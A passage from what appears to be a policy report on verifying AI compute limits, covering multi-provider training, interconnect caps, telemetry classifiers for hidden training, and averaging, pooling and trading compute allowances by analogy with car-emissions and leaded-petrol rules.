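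Rahman concludes that training of this kind could exceed every existing or proposed threshold, though at steeply rising cost. A 10²⁵ FLOP run over a 100-megabit connection would need hardware costing about three times as much as a single cluster. These results are extrapolations, because the main efficiency factors come from experiments with models of at most 16 billion parameters and at most 16 copies, and Rahman applies them to models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies.

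Our developer would lose much less, because it has only three large sites. In Rahman's model, a system with 250 billion parameters that exchanges data every 50 steps loses about 9% of its effective compute because of the gaps between exchanges. The three-provider run would then be equivalent to about 1.13 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a single cluster, before any loss from averaging three copies. Lost efficiency alone is therefore unlikely to keep a developer from splitting a run among a few big providers. The inefficiency helps the verifier slightly, because the legal measure is operations performed, which still total 1.24 × 10²⁶.

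Rahman expects monitoring internet traffic to be of little help in finding hidden sites, and instead recommends chip registries with location checks, rewards for whistleblowers, short-notice inspections and a registration rule based on memory as well as speed. Cloud providers that cooperate are in a much better position, because they know where the chips are and which customer's job is sending the data.

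### Limiting the traffic between chips

A verifier could also restrict the connections in a data centre that is supposed to serve users, to make large-scale training there impractical. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) tested this for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*.

The argument starts from a large difference in traffic between training a model and serving users. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, so a set of proposed changes to them takes up about 1.3 terabytes in 16-bit form. A group of chips that sends and receives that much every ten seconds during training needs roughly 10¹¹ bytes per second. A group of 72 chips serving users needs to move only the text going in and out, about 10⁶ bytes per second.

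Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured the difference on two servers with two Nvidia A100s each.

| Workload | Traffic between servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2–3 GB per second |
| DiLoCo, exchanging every 500 steps | Bursts of 0.15–0.20 GB per second |
| Image generation | Peaks of about 0.0007 GB per second |
| Text generation | About 0.00001 GB per second on average |

The proposed limit is 1 MB (0.001 GB) per second. In the proposal's test, DiLoCo cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but its bursts were still far above the limit. The test didn't use Covenant's heavier compression. Covenant's participants worked within link speeds of about 62 MB per second for downloads and 14 MB per second for uploads. If the exchanges filled those links, the limit would stretch the 70 seconds of communication for every 20 minutes of computing to between 16 and 73 minutes.

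Sarbakysh and Moskvin conclude that interconnect limits are promising and fairly simple to introduce, but that their own version is not secure. It runs on the operator's machines, so the operator could easily falsify the readings. It was also tested on only four chips, far fewer than a production cluster uses. The limit doesn't stop training that fits inside one group of chips, and loading a model exceeds it, so the rules need an exception for loading.

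The developer in the example might have reason to volunteer for such a limit, because its training compute stays just under 10²⁶ FLOP if provider C's chips are used only to answer users' questions. A secure restriction on C's connections would help show that they are used only for this, without revealing anything about the model or its users.

### Can chip readings distinguish training from inference?

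Training also takes about three times as many chip operations as inference for the same number of tokens, and so uses more energy. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine standard readings from Nvidia chips, taken once a second, to detect training. The readings include power, temperature and memory use. The data covers 1,404 runs on nine chip models: 867 of training, 352 of inference and 185 of other work, such as scientific simulation and cryptocurrency mining. Nearly half of the training runs were attempts to disguise training as something else.

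The resulting classifier correctly labelled 98.2% of 30-second stretches of activity. It recognised 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.1% of the other work. When the researchers left one kind of disguise out of the classifier's training data and tested it on that kind, its accuracy averaged 95.2%. It was much less reliable, at 43% to 87%, against unfamiliar disguises designed with knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier. Disguised training was easier to detect when it ran on several chips rather than one, with a detection rate of at least 99.6%.

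A 3.1% false-alarm rate matters when most jobs aren't training. Suppose a provider has 1,000 jobs, of which 50 are training, and the same error rates hold for whole jobs. The classifier would find 49 of the 50 but also flag 29 others, so more than a third of its alarms would be false. Watching a job for days instead of seconds should help, unless the classifier makes the same mistake about that job every time.

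The test machines had at most eight chips, and the results hold only if nobody can falsify the readings. A cloud company may be able to ensure this for its customers' jobs. When a cloud company supplies its own AI division, a regulator would need protection built into the hardware. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) explores measurements for cases where neither the computer nor the chip can be trusted. These measurements give signs that a chip is busy, which is less ambitious than identifying training.

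Seferis and Fist's method needs each provider to recognise training on its own chips, and Rahman and Tajdari present their classifier as the missing way to do this. The classifier would shorten the list of customers to inspect, since large inference services could be removed. But it would identify both two halves of one run and two unrelated runs as training, so an inspector would need other evidence, such as the developer's own logs, to tell them apart.

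### Reinforcement learning

The line between training and inference is clearest in pre-training. In reinforcement learning, most of the compute can go into generating the model's attempts at a task, which at the hardware level is inference.

Suppose the developer uses reinforcement learning, updating its model on the chips at A and B while C's 8,000 chips generate attempts and send back the text. C's work probably counts towards the model under the European rules, so the total is 1.24 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A classifier that correctly identified the activity on every chip would label C's work as inference, leaving a total of 9.95 × 10²⁵ FLOP. More accurate measurements wouldn't fix this, because C's chips are running inference even though their output is used for training. Rahman and Tajdari don't include reinforcement learning in their list of kinds of training. Sarbakysh and Moskvin warn that interconnect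 limits may not work for reinforcement learning or for LoRA, a technique that trains only a small number of additional parameters and so needs less traffic.

The frequency of parameter updates might still help a verifier recognise training, because chips that generate attempts need updated parameters as training proceeds, while a public service changes models only occasionally. For a model with 400 billion parameters at two bytes each, an update is 800 gigabytes, which would take more than nine days to transfer at 1 MB per second. A generous exception for loading models would remove this obstacle, so a verifier should at least record how often loading happens. Nobody has yet shown how well such a record would work in practice.

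### Which limits depend on recognising runs?

| Limit | Must the verifier separate training from inference? | Must it group jobs into runs? |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold or cap for one model, as in the EU, California and the draft treaty | Yes | Yes |
| Cap on a developer's total training compute | Yes | No |
| Required shares of a developer's compute | Yes | No |
| Cap on a developer's total compute for all purposes | No | No |
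| Limit on capacity, as in the American rule of November 2026 | No | Only if a shared job makes data centres "linked" |

A cap on total use avoids the problems in this section because it applies whether A, B and C were training one model, training three or answering questions. It still needs a complete list of providers and a reliable way to match customers across them. It also restricts a popular service as much as a dangerous training run.

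A regulator could use a developer's total compute across all its providers to reduce the number of runs it has to examine. If the total for a period is less than 10²⁶ FLOP, no run can have exceeded the limit within that period. Earlier work on the same model could still bring a run over the limit, so the regulator would have to count that compute too. A developer with a higher total could either accept that all of it counts as one run or provide evidence that some of the jobs were separate.

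## How can a limit be averaged over time or shared by a group of firms?

Suppose a regulator capped each developer's total compute at 10²⁶ FLOP a quarter. The developer with three providers, which used 1.24 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, would break the cap even if it used almost nothing for the rest of the year. The regulator could avoid this by judging the developer on its average over a longer period, or by letting it comply jointly with a firm that uses less. No compute limit in force allows either, so the best evidence on how such rules work comes from limits on car emissions and on lead in petrol.

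### Averaging, banking and borrowing

In these formulas, L is the limit for one quarter, Uₜ is a firm's use in quarter t, n is the number of quarters in the average and Bₜ is the firm's balance of unused allowance.

| Rule | Formula | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed period | U₁ + … + Uₙ ≤ n × L, checked once at the end | Use in each quarter, with jobs that cross the year's end divided by date |
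| Rolling average | Uₜ + Uₜ₋₁ + … + Uₜ₋ₙ₊₁ ≤ n × L, checked every quarter | The same, for the latest n quarters at all times |
| Banking | Bₜ = Bₜ₋₁ + L − Uₜ, and Bₜ may not fall below zero | Opening balance, use, and the age of any savings that can expire |
| Borrowing | The same, but Bₜ may fall to an agreed debt limit | Size of the debt, repayment date, evidence that the firm can repay |
| Group compliance | Sum of members' use ≤ sum of members' limits | Each member's use, dates of membership, who is liable |

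If the limit is 10²⁶ FLOP a quarter and a developer uses 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the four quarters of a calendar year, its total is exactly 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP and it meets the limit on average. But in the last quarter it uses 3.4 times the quarterly limit, and it could use all of that compute on one model. The developer would need about 109,000 chips of the kind in the three-provider example, instead of 40,000.

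With fixed years, a developer can also run two such quarters back to back. If it uses 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the last quarter of one year and again in the first quarter of the next, and 0.2 × 10²⁶ in every other quarter, it complies in both years despite using 6.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in six months. A rolling average prevents this, because after one quarter at 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP the developer can use only 0.2 × 10²⁶ in each of the next three.

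Banking permits the original sequence too. The developer saves 0.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in each of the first three quarters, so it can use 3.4 × 10²⁶ in the fourth. If savings never expire, a developer that uses 0.2 × 10²⁶ a quarter for three years could use 10.6 × 10²⁶ in the next quarter. A banking rule therefore needs an expiry date or a maximum balance.

Borrowing reverses the order, so the developer uses 3.4 in the first quarter and promises to use only 0.2 in each of the following quarters. This is much riskier for the regulator, because the developer already has its model by the time it has to cut back. It might also go bankrupt, or persuade the government to waive the cuts. An average over a fixed year allows borrowing whether or not the rule mentions it, since a developer can use the most in the first quarter.

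### Sharing a limit, and the largest possible run

Suppose firms X and Y, each limited to 10²⁶ FLOP a quarter, pool their limits. If X uses 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a quarter and Y uses 0.3 × 10²⁶, they are exactly at their joint limit of 2 × 10²⁶.

If Y uses 0.5 instead, the group exceeds its limit, and the rule has to determine which firm is at fault. The simplest solution is for the members to file their shares with the regulator before the quarter starts, for instance 1.7 for X and 0.3 for Y. Y has then clearly exceeded its share, and the regulator can act before the quarter ends.

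Averaging and pooling multiply each other's effect. If everyone else in the group stops work, the most compute that can go into one model during the averaging period is:

largest run = number of firms × number of quarters × quarterly limit

Two firms that average over a year can put 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP into a single model, and five firms can put in 2 × 10²⁷, without any of them breaking the rule. A regulator can therefore learn very little about the largest run from a group total. A regulator concerned mainly with what one very capable model could do needs a separate ceiling on the compute for any one model, counting contributions from all members. With a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP per run, X could still use 1.7 × 10²⁶ in a quarter, but would have to divide it between at least two models.

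However, a per-run ceiling requires the verifier to work out which jobs belong to the same run, which a limit on total use avoids. A simpler substitute, which needs only the totals, is a maximum for any one quarter, say 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, however much unused allowance the firm has saved or its partners have left. This would rule out the quarter at 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, though a developer could still reach 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP by training the same model all year.

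### Averaging shares

Required shares are also difficult because percentages can be averaged in more than one way. Suppose a rule requires at least 70% of chips to go to external inference, and X devotes 60% of its 1,000,000 chips to it while Y devotes 90% of its 200,000.

Simple mean: (60% + 90%) ÷ 2 = 75%

Chip-weighted share: (600,000 + 180,000) ÷ 1,200,000 = 65%

The pair passes by the simple mean but fails by the weighted share, which reflects how the chips are being used. Even if Y gave all its chips to customers, the weighted share would rise to only 66.7%, and the group would still fail. With the simple mean, X could pass by finding a partner with a thousand chips, all used for inference.

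Weighting by chip count may also be wrong. If Y's chips were each two and a half times as fast as X's, roughly the gap between a GB200 and an H100, Y's fleet would count as 500,000 of X's chips and the group's share would be exactly 70%. So the rule has to specify capacity or compute as the weight and keep it the same every quarter.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* avoids the problem by applying its proposed 70% minimum to each company separately, so X would fail. Auditors with extensive internal access would check how each company divides its compute.

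### When is an average good enough?

The argument for flexibility is that AI work comes in bursts. A developer may train one large model a year and do smaller experiments in between. A strict quarterly cap would make it stretch the large run over more quarters, or rent chips for longer than it needs them, without reducing the year's total. Faults also make use uneven. If provider B's 12,000 chips were down for 30 days, the developer in the example would lose about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which it couldn't make up in the next quarter if it was already at its limit. Sharing a limit helps firms whose busy periods fall at different times.

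Whether this flexibility does harm depends on what the limit is for. A tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same damage whether a carmaker's customers emit it this year or next, so an average over several years protects the climate nearly as well as an annual limit, provided the total stays the same. Compute is different if the danger comes from a few very capable models, because using 10²⁶ FLOP in each of four quarters can produce quite different models from using 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in one quarter. Averaging suits a limit meant to slow an industry's use of compute better than one meant to keep anyone from training a particular kind of model.

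Averaging a limit over a year also delays when a violation can be confirmed. In March, for example, nobody can say for certain that a developer has broken the limit unless it has already used the whole year's amount.

### Carmakers in Europe

European rules set a target for the average carbon dioxide emissions of each manufacturer's new cars. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (2019), manufacturers can form a pool, which then counts as one manufacturer. They nominate a pool manager, who is liable for any penalty and has to show in advance that it can pay. The penalty is:

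excess in grams per kilometre × €95 × number of new cars

Even a small excess is expensive for a large group. In the first half of 2025, a pool that included Tesla, Toyota and Stellantis registered more than 3.5 million vehicles and was 1.4 grams over its target, according to the market research firm JATO. At €95 a gram for each vehicle, the penalty would be about €466 million. If the manager doesn't pay, the European Commission notifies the members and stops treating the pool as a single manufacturer.

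Pooling hides large differences between members. Mercedes averaged 107 grams per kilometre in 2025 and Volvo 54, according to the *European Market Monitor* (2026) from the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation. Each would have had a target of about 90 on its own. The pool they shared with Polestar and Smart was only 2% over its target in the first nine months of 2025, according to ICCT's *European Market Monitor* (2025). These differences hardly matter for the climate, but in a compute pool, a member well over its own limit could be the firm training the most dangerous model. The regulator would therefore need each member's figure as well as the group's, both of which the European register records.

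#### How the figures are checked

National authorities record every new car and send the data to the European Commission, which calculates a provisional result for each manufacturer. Manufacturers then have three months to report errors. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/1907* (2026) records that 53 of the 111 car manufacturers that received provisional results for 2024 reported errors. A manufacturer has little reason to report an error that benefits it, so this step probably corrects overstatements better than understatements.

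Authorities also test cars already on the road against the emissions in their certificates. A Swedish check found a gap of 6 grams per kilometre in one family of vehicles, and the Commission corrected the figure for every vehicle in that family registered in 2024. Two car manufacturers and two van manufacturers exceeded their targets. The Commission settled these results on 29 July 2026, nearly 19 months after the end of 2024.

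#### The change to three-year averaging

The EU's CO2 target for new cars fell by 15% in 2025, to an average of about 94 grams per kilometre. After the industry lobbied, the EU let manufacturers meet the target on average over 2025 to 2027 instead of every year. The European Parliament's *CO2 emissions* explains that the change was meant to let a manufacturer balance an excess in one year by doing better than its target later. Parliament approved the change by 458 votes to 101.

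The three-year figure is weighted by the number of cars registered each year, which avoids the problem with a simple mean. For any year in which a manufacturer belonged to a pool, the calculation uses the pool's emissions and target. If a manufacturer changes pools, its result can therefore combine figures from several pools, so the checker needs a record of which manufacturers belonged to each pool and when.

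Manufacturers can now, in effect, borrow from later years. Volkswagen averaged 102 grams of CO₂ per kilometre in 2025 against a target of 93 and paid no fine, as heise's *CO₂ Balance 2025 of Car Manufacturers* reports. If its sales and target stay constant, it has to average 88.5 grams in both 2026 and 2027 to make up the difference. Provisional data from the European Environment Agency put the average for all new cars at 96.7 grams in 2025, 10 grams lower than in 2024. But ICCT's *An amendment to the CO2 standards for new passenger cars and vans* (2025) calculates that averaging effectively delays the target, which will add 26 to 51 million tonnes of emissions over the lifetime of the cars and cost drivers €10–20 billion in extra fuel.

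That estimate matters for the argument that averaging leaves the total unchanged. The manufacturers had beaten their targets between 2021 and 2024 and would have had to cut emissions sharply in 2025. Because they were allowed to catch up later, they sold more petrol and diesel cars in the meantime.

The amendment also let manufacturers form pools for 2025 and 2026 as late as 31 December 2027, by which time most of the results are known. Under a similar rule for compute, X could use 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, discover that it was over the limit and then look for a partner that happened to use only 0.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The limit would not have influenced X's decision to start the run. A compute rule should require firms to form their pool before the period begins.

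Temporary flexibility can also be hard to end. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2025/… amending Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (2025) describes the averaging as a one-off. A year later, the EESC (2026), an EU advisory body, was debating multi-year compliance for 2030 to 2032. DieselNet's *EU eases CO2 credit rules for heavy-duty vehicles* (2026) reports that the EU loosened its banking rules for lorries in March 2026 so that manufacturers can collect more credits before the 2030 target takes effect.

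Lawmakers can loosen an averaged limit by giving some products extra weight, even if the target stays the same. A European Parliament committee wants small electric cars made in the EU to count as 1.4 vehicles each, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers scale back 2035 car CO2 reduction targets amid industry pressure*. If a manufacturer sold two such cars for every eight petrol cars emitting 115 grams, its true average would be 92 grams, but the multiplier would reduce the reported figure to 85. A compute rule that gave extra weight to chips doing safety research would distort a required share in the same way.

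### Fleet averages and credits in the United States

American greenhouse-gas rules also limited the average emissions of each carmaker's fleet. According to the Justice Department, a manufacturer earned credits for vehicles that emitted less than the law allowed. It could sell the credits to another manufacturer or use them to offset its own dirtier models. Each manufacturer remained responsible for its own reports.

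Those reports depended heavily on the manufacturers' own tests. Hyundai and Kia allegedly picked favourable results from a large number of tests instead of using the average, according to Courthouse News. They had certified more than a million vehicles that would emit about 4.75 million tonnes more than stated. In 2014 they agreed to pay a $100 million penalty and to forfeit 4.75 million credits, worth over $200 million. The forfeiture was meant to put the companies where accurate reporting would have left them, as EPA's *Hyundai and Kia Clean Air Act Settlement* (2014) puts it. (EPA is the Environmental Protection Agency.)

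The General Motors case was larger and took longer to discover. Carmakers had to retest vehicles after one and four years on the road, according to Smithsonian magazine's *General Motors to Pay $146 Million For Excess Emissions*. Tests by EPA and the company found that certain models from 2012 to 2018 emitted over 10% more carbon dioxide than GM had stated in its compliance reports, according to Bloomberg News' *GM to Forfeit Emissions Credits in Pollution Settlement With EPA* (2024). The case covered 5.9 million vehicles and was settled in 2024, twelve years after the oldest models were on sale. GM gave up 50 million tonnes of credits, paid $145.8 million, and expected a total cost of $490 million, Fortune (2024) reported.

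In a compute scheme, a regulator could similarly deduct unreported compute from a developer's future allowance. This would restore the total but leave the developer with a model it should not have been able to train. An error of 10% would also be harder to notice in compute records, since the European Commission already accepts estimates of training compute that are wrong by up to 30%.

### Lead in American petrol

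In 1985 EPA cut the lead that refiners could add to leaded petrol from 1.10 grams a gallon to 0.50 in July, and then to 0.10 from January 1986. To reduce the cost, it let refiners bank lead. A refiner that used less than the standard during 1985 could keep the difference, and use or sell it until the end of 1987. GAO's *Vehicle Emissions* (1986), a report by the auditor that works for Congress, gives the formula with an example:

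lead saved = gallons produced × standard − lead used

A refiner that made 100,000 gallons in the second quarter of 1985 was allowed 110,000 grams of lead. If it used only 100,000 grams, it could bank the other 10,000. If it then made 50,000 gallons in the third quarter, the new standard allowed it 25,000 grams, and the banked lead raised that to 35,000. EPA expected banking to save refiners $226 million. It also hoped to help refiners that were still upgrading their equipment or had an unexpected breakdown. A developer would make much the same case for averaging compute.

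Refiners reported their production, lead use and balances every quarter, and each was liable for its own account. EPA checked the arithmetic and compared the two sides of every transfer, but it was not required to verify how much petrol a refiner had made or how much lead it had used, the two figures that determined everything else in the account. Shortly before banking began, employees at one refinery overstated production for a year, which led to the use of about 300 million grams of lead above the standard. The company discovered this itself and told EPA.

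GAO sampled 374 of the 724 reports for one quarter and found errors in 132, or 35%. Most were harmless, but 53 would have created about 5 million grams of unearned lead rights if EPA had not corrected them. That was a small amount compared with the 9 billion grams in the bank. The backlog was a more serious problem. The number of companies reporting had more than doubled to about 900, and EPA had one person checking reports by hand and two part-time staff entering them into a computer. By June 1986, EPA had identified 25 possible violations but acted on none of them because it had not yet decided on an enforcement policy. In two cases, refiners had sold lead rights they didn't have before EPA noticed.

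GAO did a simple check of its own, comparing the production that refiners reported to EPA with the figures they had given the Department of Energy for other reasons. For 146 of 160 refineries, the EPA figure was lower or at most 10% higher. GAO followed up on 11 of the other 14, and in three cases the company couldn't explain the difference. The same kind of check would work for compute, where the second source might be the developer's electricity supplier or its cloud providers' invoices.

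Earlier rules on lead in petrol show that the effect of an average limit depends on what it is averaged over. Large refiners once had to meet a standard of 0.5 grams a gallon averaged over all the petrol they made, including unleaded, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Small Refiner Lead Phase-Down Task Force v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1983). A refinery's leaded petrol could therefore contain 1 gram a gallon if half of its output was unleaded, and 2 grams if three-quarters was. EPA then switched to a limit per leaded gallon. A rule that requires a fixed share of compute has the same weakness, because the compute outside that share grows with the developer's fleet.

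EPA also refused to credit refiners in California for reductions that a stricter state standard already required, and a court upheld the refusal, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Union Oil Co. of Cal. v. EPA* (1987). Compute banking would raise a similar question if a developer's new data centre opened a year late. The developer would use little compute in the meantime and, without an exclusion, would bank a large allowance even though it had not chosen to use less.

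### What may rivals in a pool agree and tell each other?

For X to use 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP safely, it has to know that Y will stay at 0.3 × 10²⁶. So the two competitors have to agree on how much AI development one of them will do. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition, specifically including agreements to limit production or technical development. American courts generally treat a bare agreement between competitors to restrict output as illegal, without requiring proof of its effects. A worthy subject doesn't exempt such an agreement. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

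Firms can more easily defend sharing a limit set by the government than one they agreed on privately. If the government has already restricted X and Y to a combined 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, pooling only changes how they divide it, whereas firms that set their own limit are restricting output themselves. The AI Futures Project mostly assumes that the American government would enforce its proposals, but considers it plausible that coordination between companies would be enough for some of them. Companies that coordinated without a supporting law would first need an exemption or clear official guidance.

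Even a lawful pool could let one firm pay a rival not to compete. X might pay Y for its unused 0.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and Y would then be unable to train a model that competes with X's. To keep pools open, the European car rules require them to admit any manufacturer that asks to join, on commercially reasonable terms, and the agreement must comply with ordinary competition law. The price can stay secret, though. Nissan pools with the Chinese electric-car maker BYD, and heise reports that the amount Nissan pays is a trade secret. For compute, a regulator could also limit the share of the group's total that one member may use. At 60%, X would get 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP instead of 1.7 × 10²⁶, which would also reduce its largest possible run.

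Under the same rules, members of a pool may share only their average emissions, their emissions target and the number of vehicles they registered. Companies under common ownership are exempt. The compute equivalent would be each firm's total use, its limit and, where the rule sets a required share, its capacity. Car registrations and emissions are already in a public register, but a competitor could infer from a developer's compute use for the quarter that a large training run is under way.

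A neutral administrator could keep most of this information from the members. Providers would send their figures to the administrator, which would add them up and tell each developer only how much more it may use. The regulator would receive the full records. In a pool of two, each member could still work out the other's use, as with confidential sums between two providers. In a pool of ten, each member would learn only the combined use of the other nine. A larger pool therefore hides individual use better, but it also has more need of a per-run ceiling, because ten firms with a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP each could put 10²⁷ FLOP into one model in a single quarter.

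The administrator would need explicit legal power to collect the figures and pass them on. When EPA asked the Department of Energy for refineries' production data to check the lead reports, the department refused because the data was confidential.

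## What makes a compute allowance safe to trade?

A firm that buys a compute allowance may know nothing about the seller, whereas firms that pool a limit choose their partners. The buyer and the regulator both have to trust that the seller left the compute covered by the allowance unused. No government has issued compute allowances yet. The proposals published in 2026 borrow from emissions trading, in which a government caps total pollution, gives away or auctions permits that add up to the cap, and lets polluters trade them.

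### Permits for high-stakes training runs

Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposes requiring developers to hold tradable permits for high-stakes training runs. A regulator would identify these runs using compute thresholds and signs of a model's capability, then cap their total compute in each period. Revenue from permit auctions could pay for auditors and safety work in countries that lack them.

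Independent evaluators would also assess each developer's safeguards and the risk of misuse. Their findings would set a multiplier:

permits needed = compute × risk multiplier

Christoph doesn't suggest values for the multiplier. Suppose the developer in the three-provider example holds permits for 10²⁶ FLOP and plans a run of 1.24 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If better safeguards give it a multiplier of 0.8, it needs permits for 0.99 × 10²⁶ FLOP and can go ahead. If weaker safeguards give it a multiplier of 1.2, it needs permits for 1.49 × 10²⁶ FLOP and has to pay for almost half as many permits again.

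The regulator would enforce the scheme by auditing developers at random and raising the penalties for repeated violations. Christoph wants to make compliance cheaper than evasion without policing every run in real time. The proposal does not set the cap, the fines or the probability of an audit. Christoph acknowledges that developers might split their work to stay below the thresholds.

### A cap on serving users

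Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose nearly the opposite. They would leave training alone, because they fear that capping it would harm research, and cap the power that companies use to run models for consumers. They want to reduce pollution and give small, efficient companies something to sell. Each year, every company above a certain level of FLOP would receive free allowances:

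A = O × B × C

Here A is the company's allowance, O is its output (the FLOP it uses) and B is a benchmark for the power needed per FLOP. C is an assistance factor, normally 1, which the regulator can raise for clean energy or lower for past violations or monopolistic behaviour. If the company itself needs E watts per FLOP, it can perform F = A ÷ E. Putting the two formulas together gives:

F = O × C × (B ÷ E)

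A company that needs 20% less power than the benchmark can therefore perform 1.25 times its usual FLOP, or sell the surplus. Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to fall every year as companies become more efficient, and say this will reduce total FLOP. But if every company's E falls as fast as B, the ratio and the permitted compute stay the same. The scheme would then save electricity without limiting AI use. Companies would also gain from reporting high use in the years that determine O and low use afterwards.

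Bornstein and Bedi then calculate how trading changes a company's behaviour. Without a cap, the company chooses its use x to maximise −x⁻ᵏ − ax. The first term stands for the model's errors, which shrink as x grows, at a speed that depends on k, and a is the cost per FLOP. The best choice is:

x = (k ÷ a)^(1/(k+1))

With trading, the company can also sell an amount y at a price b, as long as x + y is no more than F. It now maximises −x⁻ᵏ − ax + by, and the best choice is:

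x = (k ÷ (a + b))^(1/(k+1)), y = F − x

The company can't sell the FLOPs it uses, so it uses fewer. For example, if k is 1 and both a and b are 0.01, use falls from 10 units to 7.1. With an allowance of 10, the company sells the other 2.9.

This result holds for one company facing a given price, but it doesn't show that allowances will have a price. If every company were like this one and had an allowance of 10 units, all would want to sell and none to buy. The price would drop to zero, and each company would go back to using 10 units.

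The calculation also assumes that the regulator knows each company's true use. Bornstein and Bedi say violators should face harsh penalties, but they don't explain how to measure or audit use. If the company could leave a tenth of its use unreported, then by the same calculation it would use 7.3 units and sell 3.5, a total of 10.7 on an allowance of 10.

Because only inference needs allowances, a company could also save money by labelling inference as research. Current labels are not designed to withstand deliberate mislabelling. According to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Anthropic's estimate that about 6% of its research compute went to safety relied on best-effort labels covering a single week.

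*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), a scenario about how governments might slow AI down, describes a third design, in which permits limit the number of chips in a country instead of their use. *Plan A by AI 2040* (2026), a review of the scenario, quotes an American cap of 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032. Such permits are easier to check because nobody has to measure utilisation or purpose, but they would need to cover enough kinds of chip. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the scenario suggests that cap-and-trade might have to extend to consumer chips if their production heads for about twice its current level.

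### From issue to cancellation

Suppose a regulator caps compute for all purposes. Each allowance permits 10²² FLOP in a particular quarter, and the regulator gives every developer 10,000 of them, or 10²⁶ FLOP. The three-provider developer needs more, so it buys 2,500 from another firm.

| Stage | What happens | The developer's account |
|---|---|---|
| Issue | The regulator creates numbered allowances that add up to the cap | Receives numbers 1 to 10,000 |
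| Transfer | The registry moves allowances from the seller's account to the buyer's | Receives numbers 17,501 to 20,000 |
| Verified use | An auditor confirms the quarter's total | 1.24 × 10²⁶ FLOP at A, B and C |
| Surrender | The developer hands over enough allowances to cover its use | Hands over 12,400 |
| Cancellation | The registry retires those numbers for good | Has 100 left to bank or let expire |
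| Penalty | The developer pays for any shortfall | Owes nothing |

Serial numbers prevent a firm from selling an allowance twice or using it again after surrendering it. They also let the regulator trace an allowance back through its owners. But a valid number proves only that the regulator issued the allowance, not that the seller could spare it.

The Acid Rain Program, which has limited sulphur dioxide from American power stations since 1995, has a registry of this kind. EPA (2024) lists separate forms for naming a power station's representative, opening a general account, transferring allowances and deducting them. EPA uses the transfer records to check compliance.

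The registry records allowances about 30 years ahead, so EPA had until 1 July 2026 to enter those for 2056. Setting compute allowances that far ahead would be unwise, because the cap would be either far too loose or far too tight. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) cites an estimate that the cumulative compute devoted to leading models doubles every six months, which would multiply it about a millionfold in ten years.

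### How a false surplus breaks the cap

Suppose two firms each have an allowance of 10²⁶ FLOP. The seller uses 0.90 × 10²⁶, reports 0.81 × 10²⁶ and sells what appears to be left over.

| × 10²⁶ FLOP | Seller | Buyer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original allowance | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Allowance after the sale | 0.81 | 1.19 | 2.00 |
| Reported use | 0.81 | 1.19 | 2.00 |
| True use | 0.90 | 1.19 | 2.09 |

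The two firms have exceeded the cap by 0.09 × 10²⁶ FLOP, even though every account balances. The registry cannot detect the excess because it moved exactly 0.19 × 10²⁶ FLOP from one account to the other.

Without trading, the same false report would have done no harm. The seller would still have been under its limit, and the buyer would have had to stop at 1.00, for a true total of 1.90. The seller would also have had no reason to understate its use. Once allowances have a price, every FLOP a firm hides is worth money, even if the firm is nowhere near its limit. The regulator then has to measure every firm accurately, not just those close to their limits.

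An error of this size would be easy to miss, since it is well within the European Commission's 30% tolerance for estimates of training compute.

### Who should answer for it?

The safest remedy is to let firms sell only a surplus that an auditor has confirmed. If the auditor finds the true figure of 0.90, the seller can sell 0.10 and the total stays at 2.00. But the auditor can't finish until the quarter is over, and the buyer needs to train its model before then. Confirmed surpluses would therefore have to be valid in the next quarter.

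A seller could safely sell some allowances earlier if it doesn't have enough chips to use them. A firm whose chips could perform at most 0.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP at full utilisation could sell 0.3 × 10²⁶ on the first day, as long as it can't rent more chips without buying allowances back. This wouldn't help the seller in the example, because if it uses 0.90 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilisation, its chips could have performed 2.25 × 10²⁶ at full utilisation.

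#### Seller or buyer liability

Under seller liability, the sale stands, and a seller whose surplus turns out to be false must replace the missing allowances and pay a fine. The buyer can go ahead with its training run without investigating anyone. Whether this deters the seller depends on:

chance of detection × (replacement cost + fine) > sale price

If a replacement costs as much as the original sale brought in, a fine equal to the price deters false sales only when the regulator detects more than half of them. If random audits catch one in ten, the fine has to be more than nine times the price. Christoph's combination of random audits and penalties can therefore work with few audits, but only if the fines are very large and the seller can pay them. Fines do little to deter a firm that sells its allowances and then goes bankrupt.

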